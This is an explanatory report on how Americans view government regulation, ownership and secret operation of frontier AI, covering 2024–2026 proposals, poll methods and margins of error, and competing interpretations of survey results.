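# Public opinion on government control and secrecy in frontier AI development

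## What a classified AI project would be, and how opinion about it is measured

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at the same work. There is no agreed test for either. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and asked for a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Americans who see "superintelligence" in a survey may now take it to mean AI in general.

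Private companies build most frontier AI systems. Some American officials and commentators want the government to take a larger part, which could range from writing rules for the companies to building AGI itself. The most far-reaching version would be a classified AGI project, in which the government directs an effort to build AGI and the law keeps its methods, progress or results secret. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and government many times since 2023, but no known poll asks directly about such a project. The evidence has to come from related questions, and its usefulness depends on what a project would involve and what a poll can measure.

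### What Washington has proposed and done

The best-known proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. On November 19, 2024, the Commission published 32 recommendations. The top one, MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

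The proposal for a Manhattan Project-style AI program was public and only advisory. A commenter in the discussion thread *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* quoted its key provision, which was broad multiyear authority to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies. Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, described the plan as a public-private partnership, while the Washington Times (2024) pointed to the secret wartime bomb project as the model. The provisions that these outlets reported concern money, contracts and priority, and do not specify what, if anything, would be secret.

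A year later, the administration made the same comparison for a different project, the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025 (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The order likens the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, but the goal is to use AI for science. The Department of Energy (2025), which leads the mission, aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The energy secretary must bring the department's resources together on a "secure, unified platform", in the words of the House Republican Policy Committee's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, while the president's science adviser provides general leadership. The government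 runs the platform and limits who may use it, but the mission's existence and purpose are public, and it is not an effort to build AGI.

In 2026 the administration moved towards agreements with the companies. An order of June 2 told the federal government to work "collaboratively" with the private sector on protecting information systems and intellectual property, as EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarizes it. On September 29 came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed along with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* stresses that no court could enforce it; Trump called it "morally binding". Each company promised four layers of control:

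- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks the monitoring;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of the company's board that receives the reports.

The accord's text is public, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of it. But the audit findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them.

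At a meeting on December 3, 2026, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire their outside auditors by December 31 and to aim for a first board review by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, 2026, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), the other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and the head of the federal personnel office, and the group answers to the president and his chief of staff. The group coordinates federal policy and does not build AI. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*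 explains that it has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and will not serve as a research laboratory. The administration has not presented it as a conventional regulator either, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

The task force's membership and assignment are public too. It is relevant to secrecy because Jay Clayton, the national intelligence chief, leads it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would now lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, a wide brief for an intelligence chief. Clayton had already called super intelligence a "national security issue" in a September interview (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). A month later, the Justice Department announced a task force to work with Clayton's group. The National Law Review's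 *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its job as coordinating law enforcement and protecting American AI from misuse.

None of these is a secret program, and neither the government's announcements nor the coverage of them up to early December 2026 describes a classified AGI project. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since a well-kept secret would leave the same record. But it means survey respondents have had no publicly known classified AGI project to form a view about.

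### Regulate, own, run

"Government control" covers at least three different arrangements, and a person can favor one while opposing the others.

Regulation means setting rules for companies that continue to build AI themselves. The United States has done little of this at the federal level. Congress had passed no law broadly regulating AI when KUNR reported Clayton's appointment, although California and some other states had acted. The accord is not regulation, because a company can withdraw from it.

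Government ownership means holding a stake in the AI companies, up to all of it. In October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for full ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), writing that a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Many readers thought he wanted to rescue the companies with public money, and three days later he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that he meant seizure. Buying shares in a healthy company, rescuing a failing one and seizing a company against its owners' will are all forms of public ownership, so a poll question that only mentions the government "owning" AI companies leaves respondents to guess which one is meant.

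To run the systems is to build or operate them. The owner and the operator can be different, as in the original Manhattan Project, where the government owned the plutonium works at Hanford and the chemical company DuPont ran them under contract. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), who work at the research institute RAND, list several current proposals of this sort in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. Under one, companies could train or deploy frontier models only at certified national AI centers. Under another, consortia of companies, universities and public laboratories would operate the models jointly.

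Sargent and colleagues' survey of 2,000 American adults, from March and April 2025, also shows how easily the levels can be confused. They first asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable systems. They then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, and one of the answers offered was "no oversight necessary". That answer is about regulating AI, while the question is about running it, so a respondent who picked "the U.S. Government" might have had either in mind.

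Secrecy is a separate question at every level of government control. A regulator could test an unreleased model for its usefulness in cyberattacks and classify the findings, so the public would know the rule but not whether a company had met it. A government shareholder could learn things about a company that it kept from everyone else, or could insist that the company publish more. A government laboratory could publish its results, announce its progress but hide its methods, or conceal its existence. Companies also keep secrets on their own. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic was letting only selected partners, such as big technology companies and banks, use its model Mythos.

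In a classified AGI project, the government directs the building of AGI and the law keeps the work secret. Someone might support the government's direction but oppose the secrecy. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The analogy also makes polls harder to interpret, because "a Manhattan Project for AI" implies scale, speed, government direction and secrecy, and people who support it could be supporting any of these.

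### How a poll works

A poll uses a sample's answers to estimate how a whole population would answer. Most recent American polls draw their samples from panels, which are standing pools of people who have agreed to take surveys, and panels come in two kinds.

Recruiters for a probability panel choose people at random, typically from a list of postal addresses that covers nearly every household. Each adult has a known chance of selection, so statisticians can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who often sign up through websites for small rewards. Pollsters make the volunteers resemble the population by picking a matched subset or weighting their answers. This is cheaper and faster, and it can work well. But nobody knows how likely a given person was to volunteer, so the margin of error for an opt-in poll depends on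 the assumption that the adjustment has corrected for whatever sets volunteers apart. Probability panels have a milder form of this problem, because many of the people selected decline to join.

Weighting makes some answers count for more than others so that the sample's makeup matches the population's. Suppose women are 51% of adults but 60% of a sample. The pollster multiplies each woman's answer by 0.85 (51 divided by 60) and each man's by 1.225 (49 divided by 40). To match several characteristics, pollsters usually use raking. They adjust the weights to fit one characteristic, then the next, which slightly upsets the fit on the first, and repeat the process until all of them fit. For the RAND survey, the panel's staff raked the sample to Census Bureau figures on gender by age, gender by race and ethnicity, gender by education, and family income by household size.

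Raking can only correct a sample on traits that the pollster measures and has a benchmark for. This matters especially for polls about AI because people who join online panels may be more at ease with technology than people who don't, so a sample with the right mix of ages and education levels could still include too many AI users.

### A worked margin of error

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a good example because the center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, published the figures needed to check its arithmetic. Between February 17 and March 20, 2026, it surveyed online 1,330 adults from a probability panel and weighted them by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region. In the survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

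The standard formula for a 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) × D / n )

where n is the number of respondents, p is the share giving an answer and D is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sampling design increase a survey's variance compared with a simple random sample. Pollsters usually set p at 0.5, which gives the widest margin.

If the 1,330 people had been a simple random sample, the design effect D would be 1 and the margin 2.7 points. But unequal weights make an estimate less stable, since a few heavily weighted people can move it. A common approximation for D is the average of the squared weights divided by the square of the average weight. The example with too many women gives only 1.03. Annenberg, which had more to correct and used a more elaborate method, reports 1.68. Dividing 1,330 by 1.68 gives about 790, so the survey is as precise as a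 simple random sample of that size. Its margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 790), or about 3.5 points, which matches the published figure.

Smaller groups have much wider margins of error. The margins in the first two rows below are Annenberg's own. Those in the party rows are approximations that apply the same design effect of 1.68 to each group.

| Group | Respondents | Equivalent simple random sample | Margin of error |
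|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,330 | about 790 | ±3.5 points |
| First half-sample | 659 | about 390 | ±5.0 points |
| Republicans | 519 | about 310 | ±5.6 points |
| Independents | 115 | about 70 | ±11.8 points |

The half-sample row applies to experiments that give random halves of a sample different wordings. Each half's result is uncertain by about 5 points, so the difference between them is uncertain by about 7 (the square root of 5² plus 5²). A wording would have to shift opinion by at least that much for researchers to reliably detect the effect in one such survey.

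Results by party also depend on how respondents are grouped. In the May edition, 72% of independents said that the government had done too little. In the August edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the figure for the same February and March interviews is 61%, because the center had regrouped respondents by party and counted people who gave no party as independents. This increased the number of independents from 115 to 162. The results for Democrats and Republicans stayed the same, at 77% and 53%.

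The August edition also covers a second round of interviews, from June and July, in which 68% said "too little". That is 2.5 points higher than in the spring, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so there may have been no rise. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, far more than the margin of error. Because 93% of the spring respondents took part again, the center could also measure how each person's answers changed. For data centers, that method gave a rise of 12.5 points with an interval of 9.0 to 16.1, narrower than the 6.9 to 16.6 from treating the two rounds as independent samples.

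The margin of error accounts only for chance in who ends up in the sample. It leaves out framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by a question's wording or context, and non-attitudes, which are answers that people make up on the spot. It also doesn't show whether a majority in a survey amounts to consent. Whoever pays for a poll usually has a say in its questions and in which results are published. A university center, a research institute and a campaign group can all buy interviews from the same panel, with the same margin of error, and get different answers by asking different questions. The best protection is to read the exact questions, which Annenberg prints in full beside its results.

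## Four readings of what the public wants

People who accept the same survey results can still disagree about what the public wants, usually because they make different assumptions about something the pollster never asked, such as whether the government should build AGI itself. Most take one of four positions: Americans would back a national project, Americans want oversight but not government operation, Americans have not agreed to anyone building AGI, or polls cannot settle the matter.

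### The public would back a national project

The case for this starts from the wish for the United States to lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on the same survey that Sargent and colleagues used. In that survey, 72% of adults rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The RAND researchers answered "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win.

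Distrust of the companies is also growing. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 52% of voters called Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future and 47% chose big government. In 2019, 58% had chosen the government and 35% the tech companies. Someone who wants America to win the AI race and fears the companies leading it has two reasons to want the government in charge. Fathom's *AI Governance* provides some direct evidence of that preference, since survey respondents favored public AI infrastructure over private companies by 50% to 37%. But "public infrastructure" could mean anything from shared data centers for universities to a federal AGI laboratory.

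Some people in the industry think politics is already heading this way. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, told the talk show TBPN in June 2026 that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the frontier labs, Fortune (2026) reported. He seemed to partly blame executives who lay off workers, attribute the layoffs to AI and then benefit from a higher share price.

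Yet the best-known advocates of a government project hardly mention public opinion. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which proposed a Manhattan Project-style program, listed its evidence in the letter that opens its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The list includes six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses, classified and unclassified briefings, and travel to Taiwan and Japan, but no surveys. The only consensus described in the letter is among the commissioners, all 12 of whom voted for the report.

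In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential case for a government AGI project in "The Project", chapter IV of his online essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects the United States to have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. His reasons are that private labs cannot keep Chinese spies from stealing their work, that no chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that competing startups would rush past safety problems. He cites no polls, and the agreement he expects is among "the leading scientists and executives and government officials". He says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", so he is mostly forecasting what Washington will do.

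Aschenbrenner compares the change he forecasts to March 2020, when the United States shut down within weeks of dismissing Covid and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. If opinion about AI changes that fast after a frightening event, current polls will be a poor guide to what people would accept afterwards.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) of the firm Gladstone AI come closer to asking what is politically acceptable. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, lab researchers and constitutional lawyers. They also spoke to dozens of congressional offices to find out "where the Overton window is today", meaning which ideas politicians will take seriously. This measures opinion in Congress, and the wider public appears in the report mainly as a beneficiary. Harris and Harris want "democratic accountability", safeguards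 like those of the nuclear chain of command so that no single person controls the technology, and an eventual "offramp" that gives ordinary Americans its benefits.

Writers who do cite polls in favor of government control tend to mean ownership. Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026) points to a poll that found significant support among Democratic voters for nationalizing AI, along with health care and railroads, and recommends public ownership as part of an answer to the cost of living. That is a long way from a secret race against China. So the polling case for a national project is mostly one that observers can put together for the project's advocates. For it to hold, several things would have to be true:

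- People who want the United States to lead would have to want the government to do the leading. Many may simply want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones.
- Distrust of the companies would have to turn into trust in the government. A voter can fear both, and the Fox question made people choose.
- People who favor public ownership because they want a share of the profits would also have to favor a government that builds AGI to win a race.
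- Support would have to survive the costs. The Commission, for example, wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its "DX" priority rating, which puts orders ahead of others in a supplier's queue.
- People would have to accept secrecy, which the questions about leadership and Big Tech don't mention.

### The public wants oversight, not government operation

Sargent and colleagues give the most careful version of this reading. They study public opinion because people who distrust the institution that provides oversight may resist its rules, even when the rules are technically sound. In their survey, more than three-quarters of respondents rated monitoring of the most capable systems at 6 or higher out of 10. Respondents who chose an institution to manage and operate those systems most often chose multinational and public-private partnerships. Sargent and colleagues conclude that the public may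 see such arrangements as "more legitimate than either unilateral national control or purely private governance".

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that has polled on AI since 2023, is blunter: "What voters decline is the unregulated option." In its survey of 1,007 likely voters, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

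These results support the first half of the reading better than the second. The institute asked voters to choose between standards and no rules, between standards and a ban, between required and voluntary review, and between standards led by the government and standards led by companies. It did not ask them to choose between regulating the companies and having the government build the systems, so a respondent who wants both strict standards and a federal laboratory would have given the same answers as one who wants only the standards.

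Sargent and colleagues did let respondents choose the U.S. government as an operator, but their partnership option is hard to interpret. It could mean the jointly run consortia they list among current proposals, and Aschenbrenner expects the government project itself to look much like that. He thinks it could be a joint venture of cloud companies, AI labs and the government, perhaps set up through defense contracts. So a respondent who chose "a public-private partnership" might have been picturing either a cautious alternative to a government project or a version of one.

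The position is still coherent, because a person can think the government is good enough at checking other people's work but would be poor at doing the work itself. The Food and Drug Administration decides which medicines Americans can buy, and hardly anyone thinks it should therefore manufacture them. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, most respondents wanted AI rules like those for pharmaceuticals.

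Some people who oppose government operation don't want much oversight either. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* argues that nationalization would end the "permissionless innovation" that produced today's leading companies, and that central control invites favoritism. It also objects to licensing and compliance rules. Its argument is about consequences, not public opinion, but it shows that people can oppose a national project without supporting mandatory standards, so pollsters need to ask about each.

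The oversight reading holds only if people distinguish between regulating AI and running it when they answer, and would reject government operation even with the safeguards they want. Their preference for oversight must also hold up when they think about falling behind China. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall), a Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, provides good evidence on this last condition. It found that 80% of adults would keep rules on AI even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

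### The public has not agreed to anyone building such systems

In 2023 Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asked how much permission developers need from society "before irrevocably changing society". Vox quoted him in an article about whether the public wanted AGI. Daniel Colson, executive director of the AI Policy Institute, told Vox that technologists set most of society's direction and that this was "extremely undemocratic". His institute had just commissioned a poll in which 63% of respondents said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence.

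The best-known version of this position is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released in October 2025. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and once the project has "strong public buy-in". The organizers object in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that companies are building potentially dangerous technology without "broad public consent".

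According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people had signed the Statement, the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among them, along with political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. Rice and Mullen dealt with the government's most sensitive secrets in those jobs, so support for the Statement isn't confined to outsiders who are suspicious of the national security agencies. The signatures show how varied the supporters are, but not what share of the public agrees with them.

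The Statement makes no exception for governments. The project the Commission proposed would fall under the ban, because what the Commission calls AGI is closer to superintelligence. A government project that aimed only for AGI in the usual sense might not be banned, and outsiders could find it hard to enforce the distinction.

A classified project would have trouble meeting either condition for lifting the ban. Outside scientists could not reach a consensus on the safety of work they weren't allowed to examine. The public could approve of the project's existence, but not of results it had not seen. The one-sentence Statement also doesn't specify how to measure buy-in, how much would count as "strong" or whether the public in question is American or global.

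The Future of Life Institute's own evidence is its 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*. The institute concluded that Americans are not "bought in" to the way AI is developing. For AI at the level of human experts, it counted 57% as not bought in, but only 17% said that nobody should ever develop it. The other 40% wanted a halt until developers had proved it safe and controllable. A government could tell this 40% that its own project was the safest way to meet their condition. The institute took the results as a mandate to "advance cautiously and responsibly", which is closer to the case for oversight than to the case for a ban.

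The AI Policy Institute's polls also found support for different policies. In 2023 a majority wanted regulation that prevents superintelligence, and in 2026 voters preferred standards by three to one over a ban on systems more powerful than today's. Opinion may not have changed between the polls, since a person could want safety standards for next year's models and also want nobody to build superintelligence.

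Vox considered the objection that inventors have never needed permission, since nobody consulted the public about the printing press or the telegraph. It replied that those inventions did not threaten to wipe out humanity, and that governments have sometimes agreed on limits in advance, as they did in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans stationing nuclear weapons in space.

The case that the public has not agreed depends on these conditions:

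- Building superintelligence would have to be the kind of act that needs prior agreement, so that silence does not count as a yes. Using a chatbot could not count as a yes either. Fox News found regular use of AI tools rising even as a majority of voters opposed data centers.
- People who answer "not until it is proven safe" would have to mean no for now, and not yes to any builder who promises safety.
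- Their objection would have to apply to a government as well as to the companies.
- Someone would have to be able to recognize agreement if it came. Otherwise the condition is a permanent ban under another name.

### Polls cannot settle the matter

There are two separate arguments for this, and a person can accept either one without the other.

One reading is that voters elect a president and a Congress to make decisions, including unpopular and secret ones, and a survey doesn't cancel that authority. Aschenbrenner comes close to saying this. He writes that "as a society, we've decided democratic governments should control the military", and he expects superintelligence to be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon. If both claims are right, existing institutions already have the authority to run it. He relies on the checks that already restrain the government's use of force,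 such as courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders.

This argument concerns normative legitimacy, or whether an institution actually has the right to decide. Polls measure perceived legitimacy, or whether the public believes it has that right. A poll showing that most people opposed a national project would be evidence against its perceived legitimacy, but a defender could reply that the government was still entitled to go ahead.

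Secrecy is the weak point in the argument from authority. Voters can't reward or punish officials for a decision they never hear about, and Congress can't check a program it doesn't know exists. Aschenbrenner concedes part of this in a footnote, where he notes that neither Congress nor even the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, says the country probably shouldn't repeat that, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AGI project. Senate confirmation would inform some elected officials but wouldn't tell voters much.

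The other argument is that the answers reflect opinions too unformed to support strong conclusions. Sargent and colleagues found that the most popular answer to their question about who should manage and operate advanced AI was "none of the above", which they treat as giving no opinion. They write that views about institutions are "less crystallized" than views about oversight. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) says in its introduction that public opinion on AI "is still catching up" with the technology. Vox admitted in 2023 that a poll about a technology that doesn't exist yet is hard to interpret.

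If people's opinions are thin, their answers should change with the question, and some do. In Fathom's survey, 83% supported slowing AGI development until people understand the risks better, but respondents split almost evenly when the question added international coordination to manage the slowdown. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found majority support each time, ranging from 59% to 78%. It accepts that the size of the majority "depends on the question". The argument that opinion is thin is therefore weak on whether people want rules and stronger on who should run the systems, where so many respondents chose no institution.

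The argument from authority holds if the officials who approve a project have the legal power to do so and remain answerable to someone who knows what they approved. The argument from thinness holds if new wording or new information reverses the majority on the questions that matter for a classified project. A small change in its size would not be enough.

### The questions that divide the readings

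Six questions separate these positions, and polls bear on some of them much more directly than others.

1. Which level of control do people mean? Anyone who claims public support for a national project needs it to be support for a government that runs AI. Support for ownership is easier to find. In a June 2026 survey by the polling firm Verasight (2026), 69% of adults backed making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund, as The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) reported. There are also many steps between rules and full control. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that Washington will tighten its control of the labs policy by policy and turn to total nationalization only as a last resort. And a government-run lab does not have to be secret. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic,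 the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning failed AI companies into national labs "under democratic control".

2. Does rivalry with China change the answer? The case for a national project needs fear of China to outweigh caution about AI, while the cases for oversight and for a ban need caution to win. The evidence looks different depending on the question. In RAND's survey 72% put American leadership above the midpoint of the scale. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, which the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) carried, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. A score of 6 out of 10 is a lower bar than "very important", which may explain part of the gap.

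3. Whom do people trust? A majority that fears Big Tech more than big government helps the case for a national project only if people would trust the officials who ran it. In the same October poll 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. That could be a judgment on one president, or it could extend to the agencies that would run a classified project under any president.

4. Would people accept secrecy? Aschenbrenner expects researchers to work in secure facilities under extreme vetting and constant monitoring. Harris and Harris published their report with passages blacked out. The Statement's signatories want a scientific consensus, which normally requires open work. None of the poll results that these writers rely on measures how much secrecy people would tolerate, so all of them are guessing on the point that matters most for a classified project.

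5. How solid are the answers? An answer that changes with the wording can still reflect a real preference. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% would ban a local data center if the alternative was one without AI-specific rules, and 38% if the alternative came with safeguards. A person who likes regulated data centers best and unregulated ones least would switch in exactly this way. It is harder to explain a switch that depends on a politician's name. Verasight tested its stock proposal with Bernie Sanders' name attached, and 48% of Republicans still supported it.

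6. Can answers amount to consent? The Statement's signatories treat public agreement as a condition for going ahead, while the argument from authority treats an election as enough. Better surveys would not end this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what a government needs from its citizens before it acts. Even people who think agreement is necessary would have to decide whether a favorable poll could supply it, or only a vote by people who knew what they were voting for.

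## Whether people want the government to regulate, own or run frontier AI

Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about regulating AI, a few about owning AI companies and almost none about the government building or operating AI systems. Chance Phillips, who commissioned one of the few polls on public ownership, suggests in Jacobin that this is because survey questions cost money, so pollsters ask about subjects that are already prominent, and nationalization rarely is. There is therefore the least evidence about the kind of control that a classified AGI project would need.

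### Regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a probability panel twice in 2026 whether the government "has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount" to regulate AI. In February and March, 65% answered "too little", 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much", so about eight people wanted more regulation for every one who wanted less. The "too much" share was still 8% in June and July.

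Unfamiliarity with AI does not explain this. In the first round, 60% of heavy users said "too little", against 67% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Optimists were more satisfied, but according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country still wanted more regulation, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative one.

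The question does not specify what kind of regulation people want. A respondent might be thinking of privacy, children's safety, layoffs or superintelligence. It also refers only to "the government", and people are less sure which government should regulate AI. When Annenberg asked in the first round whether Washington or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure. The AI Policy Institute found that only 16% of likely voters would bar the states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. A large majority for more regulation therefore includes many people who do not want Washington to have all the power over AI.

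The AI Policy Institute asked more directly who should be in charge. It surveyed likely voters from opt-in panels on June 10 and 11, 2026, with a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, with 14% unsure. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. For most such choices, the institute presented the strongest objection to each side, which is a harder test than asking whether people like an idea. Among Democrats, 67% favored government-led standards, compared with 61% of Republicans. Support for required review was much lower among voters under 35, at 50%, than among older voters.

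According to a chart headline in the institute's report, more than 65% of Republicans support every oversight measure it tested, but the same report puts their support for government-led standards at 61%. Republicans do support regulation, but fewer of them prefer the government to companies than prefer mandatory standards to no regulation (77%).

The AI Policy Institute also asked whether the federal government should test the most capable models for national security risks. Of its eight questions about federal oversight, this one drew the least support, with 59% in favor and 23% against. It was also one of the few proposals that Republicans supported more than Democrats did, by 65% to 56%. Of the forms of regulation, national security testing comes closest to involving the agencies likely to run a classified project, but the security purpose does not seem to increase public support.

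Polls from the autumn show similar majorities, although their questions are less precise. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 91% of adults thought it very or somewhat important that the United States establish guardrails for AI. Some 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But outside engineers or a private standards body could write "independent" standards, so the 86% may include people who would prefer that the government not write them.

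CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18. Americans tended to think that companies and the government should manage AI together, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. They doubted that companies would manage it responsibly on their own. These views favor a government check on AI companies that would still help manage the technology.

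In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The 8 in 10 who wanted the government to keep AI under human control could include both people who want strict licensing and people who want the government to take over the laboratories.

In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 81% of adults supported letting the federal government stop companies from releasing an AI system "found to pose a risk". Support was similar among Democrats (83%) and Republicans (80%), according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). The survey covered 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Verasight recruits its panel partly through random mailings and text messages and partly through online advertising.

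A veto over individual products is a strong power, but the question made it easy to say yes because it assumed that someone had already found the risk and had no "not sure" option. A few questions later, Verasight asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and let people say they were unsure. 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. Among those who chose a side, 77% chose the government (49 out of 64), close to the 81% who backed the veto. The questions differ in other ways, but this suggests that the 81% includes many people who lean towards government authority without having thought much about it, and hardly any who lean towards the companies.

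### Ownership

Most of the evidence that Americans want public ownership of AI companies comes from the same Verasight survey, which randomly split respondents into two groups. One group of 849 people read that "a Senator" had proposed a law to create "a fund owned by the American public", to which AI companies would have to give 50% of their stock. In this group, 21% strongly supported the proposal, 48% somewhat supported it and about a third opposed it. The other 841 people read the same text with Sen. Bernie Sanders named as the sponsor, and 64% supported the proposal, including 24% who strongly supported it.

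Naming Sanders may not have reduced support overall, because the 5-point difference is within the margin of error. Verasight's reported margin implies a design effect of about 1.4, which gives each half of the sample a margin of about 4 points and the difference between them a margin of about 5.5. Support fell more among Republicans, from 59% to 48%. If Republicans made up a third of each half, the margin on that difference would be about 10 points, so the drop is probably real but only just exceeds the margin.

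Support for the proposal is broad but mild. More than two-thirds of the people who backed the version without Sanders' name did so only "somewhat". They also knew very little about the bill, since Sanders introduced it on June 18, the day Verasight began interviewing.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, explained how the law would work:

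- The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock, in shares, into a fund that belongs to the public.
- An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list that Congress supplied, and the Senate would confirm them.
- The commission would use its voting shares to block decisions that it thought would hurt Americans and to push for policies that would help them.
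- Large companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public's stake was in the AI business.
- The fund would pay an annual dividend, at first 5% of its value. At the office's estimate of $7 trillion, that is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for every person in the country.

The commission could vote its shares, so this would be more than a financial stake. Fortune (2026) reported that the government would also gain seats on the companies' boards. If the shares carried half of all the votes, the commission could block any shareholder decision but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one. The companies' own staff would still build and operate the AI. The bill is therefore a form of government ownership, though it would give a public body some say over the engineers' work. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026)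 described it as a transfer of "wealth and power", but Verasight's question mentioned only the wealth.

Respondents did not read about the commission, the votes, the break-ups or the dividend, and they did not see the word "government". Schena (2026) told readers that Americans had answered a question about a sovereign wealth fund, which he explained as a "government-run fund", but neither phrase was in Verasight's question. The difference matters because a person may like the idea of the American public owning half of OpenAI but dislike federal officials voting the shares.

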